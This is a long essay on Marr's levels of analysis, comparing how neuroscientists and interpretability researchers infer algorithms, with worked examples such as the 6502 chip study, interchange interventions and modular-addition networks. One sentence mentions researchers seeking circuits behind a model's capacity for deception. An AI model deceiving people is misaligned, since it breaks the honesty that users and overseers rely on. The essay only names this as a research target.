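3. We are therefore more likely to understand an algorithm by studying the problem than by examining the mechanism that carries it out.

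Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He also thought it was no use trying to understand the fast Fourier transform by looking at the transistors of the computer running it.

The first premise works well for judging a sound's direction, because any animal with two ears could use the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other, whatever its neurons are like. The premise works less well where a brain's limits restrict what it can compute. If van Rooij and her colleagues are right, no brain computes an intractable function, however well that function suits the problem.

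The premise is also useful only to investigators who have identified the problem correctly, and Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about this. In their example of the eye-movement circuit, theorists quickly realised that the circuit integrates velocity. But even this success of task analysis started with data, because recordings had already shown that velocity signals went in and position signals came out. With the praying mantis, it was easy to start from the wrong problem by assuming that the animal has to match points between its two eyes.

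The second premise is true of digital computers, but it weakens the conclusion. If many algorithms can carry out a computation, we can't infer from the computation alone which one a system uses. *Connecting levels of analysis in the computational era* (Naud and Longtin, 2023) makes this point about Marr's own early theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps tune movements. There are many ways to control muscles, and some are inefficient or hard for neurons to carry out, so "tuning movements" does not specify a procedure. Marr and Poggio similarly wrote in 1976 that the algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as the computation.

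The loose coupling between Marr's levels is also a problem for starting from the mechanism, because the same transistors can run almost any algorithm. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that an investigator can learn from the task which quantities to look for, but usually not which of several candidate algorithms the network uses.

### Pillow's objections

The neuroscientists Jonathan Pillow and Máté Lengyel debated Marr's levels at a symposium in his memory in September 2019. They published their arguments in 2024, followed by short rebuttals. Pillow once revered the framework and still thinks it has some value, but he objects to using it as the default way of thinking about the brain.

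His main complaint is that starting from the task has worked only for fairly easy problems, such as locating a sound. For a hard problem like recognising objects, it is difficult even to say in useful terms what the system should compute. Marr's own tools, including zero-crossings and the 2½-D sketch, turned out to be dead ends in computer vision, and programs that learned from large sets of images overtook them.

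Meanwhile, experimenters were finding things in the brain that no analysis of a task had predicted. Each grid cell, in a region next to the hippocampus, fires at many places in a room, and those places form a regular triangular pattern. In hippocampal replay, cells in a resting rat's hippocampus fire in the same order as they did when the rat ran along a track, but much faster.

These are good examples of discovery, but neither is an algorithm. A firing pattern is at most an intermediate quantity, and researchers had to think about tasks, such as tracking one's position while moving, to find out what it is for. Marr had proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus stores memories temporarily before the neocortex takes them over, which suggested a possible use for replay once experimenters had found it. The success of trained vision programs shows only that engineers can build a system that recognises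 objects without first analysing the task, not that they know what procedure the system uses.

Pillow also argues that the levels don't separate in brains as they do in computers. He quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that if "the connection is the computation", Marr was absolutely wrong. In deep learning, too, what a network can compute often depends on its architecture and training rule. The circuits in owls and flies suggest that some algorithms depend on their hardware more than others. The owl can use its algorithm because its neurons fire in time with very high-pitched sounds, so the hardware matters a great deal. But the fly and the locust can both run a ring attractor, even though their circuits have different shapes, so that algorithm is fairly independent of the wiring.

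Pillow's last objection is that the three levels are an arbitrary way to classify research. Recurrent neural networks, for example, could belong to any level, depending on how one frames the problem. He finds it more useful to ask whether a model is meant to describe data or to show the best way to achieve some goal.

This objection is weaker if the levels classify questions instead of models. Someone can ask of the same recurrent network what function it computes, what steps it takes, or which weights carry out those steps. Separating the levels from physical size also helps. Naud and Longtin point out that even a single neuron can have a function. For instance, many neurons fire less as a stimulus continues, which helps them stay sensitive to changes despite their limited firing rate.

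Lengyel (2024) argues in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience* that the levels are still valuable nearly 40 years after Marr's book. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe Lengyel's position as pluralistic and say it builds on Marr's original insight. The levels can be useful even if Marr was wrong about where to start, so the two debaters may disagree less than their titles suggest.

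### One explanation from three levels

Bechtel and Shagrir argue that a full explanation needs all three levels because each supplies something the others leave out. In one of their examples, from cell biology, two components inhibit each other. John Tyson and colleagues modeled this arrangement and found that it can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on but stays on until the input becomes much weaker. If it turns on at 8 and off at 3, for example, an input of 5 leaves it in its current state.

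This behaviour comes from how the parts are organised, so we could not infer it from a list of the parts. It is the same whether X and Y are proteins or groups of neurons. We have to look at what the cell does to learn why it needs such a switch, and study these particular proteins to learn whether they can form one.

Other philosophers give the upper levels less independence. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat descriptions of the computation and the algorithm as sketches of a mechanism that physical detail would complete. On either view, a procedure that nobody has connected to the physical system is an incomplete explanation. The two sides disagree about whether the procedure still explains anything extra once the physical details are known. The switch suggests that it does, because someone who knew every detail of one cell would still not know that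 a different cell works the same way.

### Should learning be a level?

In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) proposed adding two levels to Marr's three, with learning directly above the computational level and evolution at the top. He suggested that describing how a system learns, and its prior assumptions, could be more useful than describing what it learns.

Poggio illustrated this with object recognition. By his rough estimate, moving an object around a small part of the visual field produces 1,000 different images, and rotating it in depth multiplies that number by 1,000. Turning it within the image and changing its size each multiply the number by 10. That makes 100 million images of one object, while people can probably distinguish no more than 1,000 types of dog. He concluded that the visual system's main problem is to learn to ignore changes in viewpoint.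 If so, a learner could recognise a new face from about one example, instead of having to see it from every angle.

This is still task analysis, but the task is to learn. For that reason, Keith Nishihara, one of the colleagues whose comments Poggio printed, thought learning should have its own three levels: the mathematics of learning, a particular learning algorithm and a physical mechanism. Joel Leibo, another colleague, asked whether evolution was just one more learning algorithm. Nishihara's arrangement seems clearer, because a system's method of learning is a different procedure from its method of doing the task, and an investigator could know exactly how a system learns without knowing how it does the task. The simulated fly networks, for example, shared their wiring and their training task but did not all end up with the same mechanism.

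Poggio was right that learning is important, but he expected the important advances to come from learning systems other than deep networks. In the same paper he said deep networks were probably "just a distraction", a few months before one won the leading image-recognition competition by a wide margin.

### Neuroscience methods on a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what happens when investigators start from the mechanism and have almost unlimited data. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of some chips, photographed the circuits under a microscope and built a simulation that reproduced the state of every wire and all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run real games.

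Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. Small stores called registers hold the numbers, each circuit consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard methods from neuroscience would produce a similar description.

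They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started each game up and ran it for ten seconds. Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike". Some of their results were:

| Method | Result | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, such as those that store a state | There is only one physical type |
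| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for all three games and 186 for only one | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare spikes with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness | The tuned examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products |
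| Use one region's past activity to predict another's | Registers appeared to affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* there was no effect in the other direction | Each affects the other |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip carries out instructions |

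Several of the methods found something real, and the wiring diagram also made the simulation possible. But no one would have learned from any of the results that the chip fetches instructions or contains an adder.

Disabling transistors had the advantage of being an intervention, but the experiment tested a poorly chosen behaviour. Starting a game uses many different operations, and the experiment recorded only whether the first frame appeared. Jonas and Kording say that the results would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

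An experimenter could test an adder by disabling the part that carries from the lowest digit. In binary, 1 + 1 requires that carry and 1 + 2 doesn't, so 1 + 1 should give 0 while 1 + 2 still gives 3. Every sum that needs the carry should come out too low by exactly 2, a pattern that a fault in a different part would be unlikely to produce. The test requires no better equipment than Jonas and Kording had, only a candidate algorithm and control over the inputs.

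### Is a brain enough like a chip?

Jonas and Kording themselves list several differences between the chip and a brain. Neurons are analogue and noisy, and each typically has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Brains do far more in parallel. A small team designed the chip over a few years, while brains evolved. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is small and behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters could observe and change anything in it.

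A more serious difference is that the chip is a general-purpose machine. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, outside the processor, so no transistor could be dedicated to the game. An animal stores much of what it can do in the connections between its neurons, so damage to particular neurons can affect one behaviour more than others, as blocking T4 cells did in the fly. The chip therefore makes the lesion method look worse than it may be in a brain.

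The comparison is also a little unfair to neuroscientists, who usually control what an animal sees and does. Haag and colleagues, for example, chose stimuli for which two known algorithms predicted different responses. Jonas and Kording describe their work as a check on the naive use of these methods. Their work is good evidence that collecting more data won't by itself produce an algorithm, but weaker evidence against careful experiments on mechanisms.

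### Behaviour before circuits

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) draws a stronger lesson from cases like this one. It argues that careful study of tasks and behaviour is the best way to discover the component processes and their algorithms, and that experiments on neurons should usually come afterwards, to test whether particular circuits carry out those processes.

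Part of their reason is that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to several behaviours. They also point to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know its genome, its cell types and the connections of all its neurons, but still only partly understand how these produce its behaviour.

Krakauer and colleagues use mirror neurons as their main example of what goes wrong when interpretation starts from neurons. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that the cells let the monkey understand what the other individual intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that the experiments included no independent behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything, so "understanding" was only an interpretation of the firing.

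The behaviour has to matter to the animal, because an unnatural laboratory task might produce neural activity that the animal never otherwise uses. For example, young zebrafish turn both eyes inwards only when they detect prey, so an experimenter can show a fish artificial prey on a small screen and tell from its eyes whether it is hunting.

Krakauer and colleagues also compare behaviour to chess, which anyone can understand without knowing what the pieces are made of. But we can't learn from the rules how a player chooses a move. De Groot learned something about how players choose by having them think aloud, which supports studying behaviour in detail. Sternberg's memory experiments show a limit of this approach. His response times were very precise, but both a serial search and a parallel search with shared capacity could explain them.

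### What each order of work misses

These positions are closer in practice than they sound. Pillow accepts that starting from the task sometimes works. Krakauer and colleagues want behavioural work to come first, but expect neural results to improve it afterwards. Bechtel and Shagrir describe constraints in both directions. The information available in the environment limits which algorithms could work, and the system's components limit which ones it could carry out.

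Poggio says the original idea was to study a nervous system at all levels at once. He and Werner Reichardt argued for this in a 1976 paper on the fly, because findings about behaviour help researchers ask better questions about cells. Their top level was behaviour, but Marr persuaded Poggio to replace it with computation, and the advice to work on all the levels together almost disappeared.

People who start from the task often stop too early. *Thirty years after Marr's Vision* notes that Bayesian approaches try to explain behaviour at the computational level alone, and *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025) criticises this literature for often skipping the algorithm or only sketching it. People who start from the task can also miss any procedure that nobody has thought of. For example, Jeffress's model gave researchers no reason to expect that blocking inhibition would change which delays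 a gerbil's neurons prefer.

People who start from the mechanism tend to collect signals without knowing what they are for. Edelman makes this criticism of the research that followed the discovery, around 1960, of neurons that respond to edges in an image. The discovery led to thousands of studies but, in his view, little understanding of the general principles of vision. The chip's brightness-tuned transistors show that a signal can look meaningful but have no direct role in the function it seems to serve.

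Both approaches must also connect the algorithm to something measurable. Naud and Longtin point out that an algorithm contains no physical quantities, so comparing it with a recording requires a model of the physical parts, which researchers often assume without noticing. The dispute over whether T4 cells multiply is partly this kind of problem, because calcium and voltage recordings gave different answers.

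## What changes when the system is a trained network

Anyone with a trained network's weights can read its internal states exactly, so disputes like the one over calcium and voltage recordings don't arise. But several methods used on people and animals rely on conditions that a network may not meet.

| Method | What it relied on | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving rules from the physical world | Known facts about the input | Possible for images, harder for text |
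| Thinking aloud | People report what they are attending to | A model's account of its steps is more output, and may be wrong |
| Response times | More steps take more time | Fails for a single pass through the network |
| Rational analysis | A known goal and environment | Developers know the training objective and data, but the network may have learned a different task from the one they had in mind |
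| Borrowing an algorithm | Measuring the predicted quantities on single trials | Holds exactly |
| Checking a mapped circuit | Wiring, recordings and interventions | Holds, and the strength of every connection is known too |

### What gets easier

Lappalainen and colleagues had to estimate the strengths of the fly's synapses, but researchers can read an artificial network's connection strengths directly from its weights. A network also produces the same internal states each time it runs on the same input, unless someone adds randomness. Researchers therefore don't need to average over trials, which may have made steps in neural activity look like ramps in LIP.

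Researchers can also change a network's inputs, retrain it and see what it learns, whereas Harper and McAlpine could only calculate which neural delays would suit an animal with a larger head. Researchers can also train copies from different random starting weights to see whether the same algorithm appears each time.

These advantages depend on money and access. Retraining the largest models is too expensive for most researchers, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that many leading companies keep their weights and training data private. Outsiders can study only the behaviour of those companies' models, much as Sternberg did with his students.

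Another advantage is that a network's builders specify its training objective, while neuroscientists have to infer something similar for each brain region (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024, *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*). But *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) observes that we still fail to predict many of a language model's abilities, even though we know its hardware, code and objective.

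### What gets harder

A standard network does the same number of multiplications for every input of a given length, so it would take the same time to search any list of digits padded to that length, whatever its algorithm. The nearest substitute for response time is depth, the number of layers the input passes through before a particular quantity appears. For a model that writes out its reasoning, the length of the text might also serve, but it reflects the written procedure and may miss steps inside the network.

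Arguments from evolution don't carry over to trained networks either. Resource-rational analysis requires knowing which resources are scarce. Brains have to save energy, but the usual training objective doesn't penalize a network for using extra units, so we can't rule out a candidate algorithm for being wasteful. He et al. add that learning in brains may act more locally, which could produce more separate modules. If so, a part that does only one job may be harder to find in a trained network than in a brain.

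Human descriptions of the task can also mislead. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape, although their builders had meant to train them to recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues point out that we could say the networks recognise objects by texture, or that their task is texture recognition. An investigator who assumed the networks used shape would look for steps they might not contain.

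Researchers often have no candidate algorithm to start from. Engineers usually train a network because nobody knows how to write a program for the task. Simple mathematical tasks are an exception, which is one reason researchers study them so much.

### How depth and architecture limit the algorithm

In a network without loops, a unit can use only results from earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. Suppose each layer can compare numbers only in pairs. Scanning eight numbers for the largest takes seven comparisons in a row, while a knockout tournament takes three rounds. A network with three such layers could run the tournament but not the scan. Marr and Poggio's 1976 stereo network took 14 rounds to find a surface, so a network without loops would need 14 layers to copy it one round at a time.

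A single layer can't do some tasks, such as computing exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit gives the inputs weights *u* and *v*, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. It must output 0 for (0, 0), so *t* is at least 0. It must output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so *u* and *v* are both greater than *t*. But then *u* + *v* is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1).

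Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used network depth to list candidate algorithms for XOR. They assumed that each neuron either passes on a value or computes AND or OR, so a network of depth *d* can compute only formulas nested at most *d* deep. Even at depth 3, 56 different formulas remained.

Such limits depend on what a single layer can do and on the type of network. A unit that takes a weighted sum can add eight numbers at once, so it doesn't need a running total. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a recurrent network reads text one word at a time and updates a fixed-size summary, while a transformer, the design behind modern language models, processes the whole input together. A transformer can therefore access an early word directly, but a recurrent network can use that word only if its summary has kept the information.

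A language model can get around the limit on depth by writing out intermediate results. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can take more steps than it has layers.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends checking whether the architecture can solve the proposed task before looking for an algorithm. This check is like van Rooij's tractability test for theories of the mind. If the architecture can't solve the task, the network must be doing something else, such as solving only the easier cases.

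### Swapping states in a three-number sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and someone proposes that it computes *a* + *b* first and then adds *c*. To test this with an interchange intervention, they pick a group of units that might hold *a* + *b*. They run the network on 4, 5 and 9 and save the state of those units. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, which normally gives 6, but replace the units' state with the saved one. The new output depends on what the units hold:

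| What the units hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| *a* alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The final total | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |

Researchers need to choose the numbers carefully. If the saved state came from 4, 5 and 6, the output would be 12 whether the units held *a* + *b* or *b* + *c*. They therefore repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

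### Why several explanations can pass

Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm. Suppose a network keeps the three numbers in separate units and a final unit adds them all at once, so it never computes *a* + *b*. An investigator using a method that looks for quantities spread across several units might change the total of the first two units while keeping their difference fixed. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, raising that total from 3 to 9 changes the first two units to 4 and 5. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, so the network passes the test for (*a* + *b*) + *c*. Raising the total of the last two units from 5 to 14 in the same way gives 1 + 6.5 + 7.5 = 15, so the network also passes the test for *a* + (*b* + *c*).

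The investigator could notice the problem by comparing the states for 1, 4, 3 and 2, 3, 3. Units that held only *a* + *b* would be in the same state for both inputs, but here the states differ. This difference wouldn't rule out the algorithm, because a network could compute the sum and also keep the separate numbers.

Méloux and colleagues tested how often such ambiguity arises by checking whether explanations of networks are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets the usual criteria. They used networks small enough to search thoroughly, starting with one that had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR perfectly.

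One search started from the network. It covered every circuit, meaning every way of keeping some neurons and connections and removing the rest, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. A second step looked for logic gates that could describe each neuron in these circuits, and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. A neuron can fit several gates because the gate depends on which levels of activity count as 0 and which as 1. If a neuron's activity is 0 for (0, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 2 for (1, 1), counting everything above 0 as 1 makes it an OR gate, while counting only 2 as 1 makes it an AND gate.

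The other search started from two formulas for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for their intermediate steps. It found 159 perfect matches between a formula and a set of neurons, including matches for both formulas.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% did in the formula search. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

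These counts are too high for someone who only wants to know the algorithm, because the same formula in two sets of neurons counts as two explanations. XOR also has just four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But Méloux and colleagues also found ambiguity in a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

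Simplicity could not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They also consider accepting several explanations if each one helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it doesn't show which steps the network takes.

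*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that resembles Anderson's 1978 argument about mental representations. To compare a network with an algorithm, an investigator needs a map from the network's states to the algorithm's quantities. If the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. The map can do the computation itself, for example by reading *a* and *b* from the network and adding them. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which take weighted sums. But that restriction doesn't remove all the ambiguity, because the three-number example needs only sums and differences.

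The evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. It found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function, which suggests that they implement one algorithm in several places. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices analysts make when searching for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both results can be right, since one study changed the inputs and the other changed the analysis. A language model's confidence in its answer may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when confidence is low and less common when it is high.

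### Predicting failures from next-token prediction

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used the training objective of language models to predict the models' mistakes. Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for knowing which text is common, so they expected models to do better when the correct answer was probable text, even in tasks such as counting, where its probability shouldn't matter.

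Ku and colleagues describe results from GPT-4 that confirmed this. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, probably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. It also decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable series of words.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a rough count makes 29 three times as likely as 30, but 30 is ten times as common in text. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 3 in favour of 30, so the model answers 30. If a more precise count favoured 29 by 100 to 1, the model would answer 29.

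The prediction succeeded as analysis at the computational level, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. A model that answered 30 for every list of about the right length would score 100% on 30 and 0% on 29 without counting anything. Its wrong answers would distinguish it from a rough counter, whose wrong answers should rise and fall with the true number. For the cipher, He and colleagues suggest thinking about a search for probable tokens instead of looking for a circuit that decodes ciphers. That seems too strong. GPT-4 would hardly ever guess an improbable series of words by chance, so the 13% suggests that it was also decoding.

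GPT-4 came out in 2023, so these figures don't show how well current models count. A model that reasons in text can number the letters one by one, which replaces one improbable answer with many probable steps. For such a model, the same analysis would predict a smaller gap in accuracy between 29 and 30 letters.

### Visual search in vision-language models

Declan Campbell and colleagues took their tests from the psychology of vision. In one kind of search, the target has a unique feature, such as a red circle among blue circles. In a conjunction search, only the target's combination of features is unique, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles. In people, the first kind of target seems to pop out, while conjunction searches take longer as the number of objects grows. In 1980, Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade took this as evidence that people check the objects one at a time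 in conjunction searches.

Vision-language models show a similar pattern in their accuracy. They do well when the target has a unique feature, but get worse at conjunction searches as more objects appear. According to Ku and colleagues, this suggests that the models process all the objects in parallel and that objects with shared features interfere with one another. Researchers have taken a similar pattern in people as evidence for serial search instead.

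More than one algorithm could produce the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model checks objects one at a time but can check only eight, and answers "no" if it hasn't found the target. If half the images contain a target, its accuracy would be 100% with eight objects, 75% with 16 and 62.5% with 32. The model could still find a uniquely coloured target by some quicker method.

Another of Campbell's results is harder to explain this way. When the models described scenes with several objects, they sometimes combined the colour of one object with the shape of another, and did so more often when the objects' features made confusion more likely. It is not obvious why a model that examined each object separately would mix up their features. This is good evidence for interference and somewhat weaker evidence that the whole search is parallel.

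We also know from a transformer's design that each layer processes all parts of the input together, but we don't know whether the model picks out different objects in successive layers. With access to the weights, an investigator could alter the model's internal state for one object at a time, layer by layer. If the model checks objects in turn, these changes should stop affecting the output at a different layer for each object.

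### Three proposals for using Marr's levels

Vilas and colleagues propose four levels of explanation for networks: the task, the algorithm, the basic operations, and the parts that carry them out. This is close to the original 1976 scheme, which had a separate level for mechanisms. But a network can learn its basic operations during training, so the investigator has to discover them.

Their example is recalling that Paris is the capital of France. In their candidate algorithm, "France" raises the scores of words associated with France, "capital" raises the scores of capital cities, and the model picks the word with the highest total. If an association with France is worth 3 points and an association with "capital" is worth 2, Paris gets 5, "euro" 3 and Rome 2. The basic operation could be adding particular information whenever the input matches a stored pattern, which several kinds of transformer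 layer can do.

Vilas and colleagues want researchers to use severe tests, which a wrong explanation would very probably fail. Researchers can check how severe a method is by trying it on a system whose design is already known, as Jonas and Kording did with the games console chip.

They also disagree with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who proposed studying networks "without a priori theories". In this approach, researchers break a network into its smallest parts, observe and disturb them, and gradually build an explanation. It was partly a response to studies that had looked for human concepts inside networks and sometimes reached misleading conclusions.

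Vilas and colleagues object that nobody can work without assumptions, because researchers must choose which parts to study, which inputs to use and how to interpret the results. For example, some researchers assumed that single neurons were the right parts to study, but later work suggested that networks often store information in combinations of neurons. Vilas and colleagues also compare the approach to efforts to map all the brain's connections, which produced less understanding than their supporters had promised.

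The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that starting from a theory is safer. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations whether they started from the network or from a formula. An investigator who starts from a favourite algorithm may conclude that a network uses it when it doesn't. Vilas and colleagues accept this risk and recommend working in both directions, so that findings from each can correct the other.

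He and colleagues emphasise behaviour more. They think researchers often look for the circuits behind an ability such as deception before establishing what the model can do and when it does it. They also warn that networks can compensate for damage, so removing a part may have little effect even if the model normally uses it. The monkeys similarly recovered their decision-making while LIP was still inactive. Artificial units are also much simpler than neurons, which may make it harder to separate the algorithm from its implementation.

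Ku and colleagues rely most on methods from psychology, which work even when a company keeps the weights private. In one test, the model estimates the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't, which should add up to 1. GPT-4's answers deviated systematically from rules of probability like this one, much as people's do. Like the counting errors, these results narrow down the possible algorithms but don't show which one the model uses.

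### When a symbolic description fits but the steps don't

Many candidate algorithms consist of rules for manipulating symbols, such as the rules of grammar, logic or arithmetic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rules may correctly describe what a network approximates without describing how it does so.

Griffiths and colleagues point out that people who understand "dogs chase cats" also understand "cats chase dogs". Psychologists have long taken this ability to recombine familiar parts as evidence that the mind works with symbols. Large language models now largely share this ability, although they represent words as lists of numbers and their designers didn't build in rules of grammar. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such behaviour is no longer good evidence that people or networks use symbolic algorithms.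 Symbolic rules still help explain the behaviour at the computational level, because the networks learned from text, computer code and mathematics that people produced by following such rules.

Errors can help show whether the rules of a task also describe the steps a system takes. An argument's validity depends only on its logical form, but both people and language models are more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. A procedure that applied only the rules of logic wouldn't have this bias.

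The argument doesn't show that every network lacks symbolic steps. Griffiths and colleagues think networks probably fall somewhere between carrying out the rules exactly and containing nothing like them. They also describe parts of language models that copy text almost regardless of its content, which is much like an operation on symbols.

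## Proposing and testing algorithms for addition in trained networks

The best-studied small network trained to add uses a method that few people would have proposed beforehand, even though addition should be the easiest case for getting from a task to an algorithm. Anyone who trains such a network knows exactly which function it should compute and can write down several ways to compute it before looking inside.

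### The obvious candidates

Much of the research uses addition modulo a number *p*, where the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo the prime 113, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs.

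Task analysis suggests two candidate algorithms for addition modulo 113. The network could store every answer in a lookup table, in which case it should fail on sums it hasn't seen. Or it could add normally and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. It should then contain one quantity that grows with the total, from 0 to 224, and another that switches on when the total reaches 113.

The lookup table hypothesis was right at first. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network got all its training sums right but still failed on the others. By about 10,000 passes, it also got nearly all the unseen sums right, which a lookup table can't do. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

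Adding and subtracting is a poor candidate because it relies on a growing total, which requires information about size that the network never gets. A more careful task analysis could have caught this. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input shows that 5 is larger than 4. The sums don't show it either, because every correct sum stays correct if you replace each number with three times itself, modulo 113. The network therefore can't learn from the data which symbol means 1, let alone how to order the symbols by size.

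### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found the network's method by starting from the mechanism. They noticed that its weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers changed, and worked out a procedure that would explain this:

1. Place each number on a circle, so that *a* becomes the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the whole number *k* is the frequency.
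2. Find the position of *a* + *b* with two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 with the single frequency *k* = 1. Each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. Their angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the position of 1. The scores cos(2π(8 − *c*)/7) are:

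| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

At no point does the procedure check whether 8 is larger than 7, because going around the circle takes care of that.

One frequency isn't enough in practice for addition modulo 113, because the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998. At frequency 14, these answers are 8 too high or 8 too low. They score −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules them out. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

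### How well the evidence supports it

The network's intermediate quantities closely matched those the algorithm predicts. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the hidden units' activity that affected the output, two for each frequency. The activity along each was close to a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), which explained 93% to 98% of its variance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's final scores.

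They also ran ablations, removing parts of the network's activity to see what changed. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the hidden units' activity, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

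The same ablations showed that the circle method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes into training, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The network lost its memorised answers only after that, because the training program kept pushing the weights towards zero and the circle method needed smaller weights than memorisation did. For thousands of passes the network contained both a lookup table and the circle method, so there was no single answer to which algorithm it used. Vikrant Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between these two solutions. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising.

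Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31. We should expect the frequencies to vary like this if the symbols have no natural order, since no frequency then has an advantage over the others.

The method also appears in other networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages, and found that five wave components were necessary and sufficient for good performance. It predicted that networks that had to pick the larger of two numbers would not have the same components, because that answer depends on how numbers are ordered by size.

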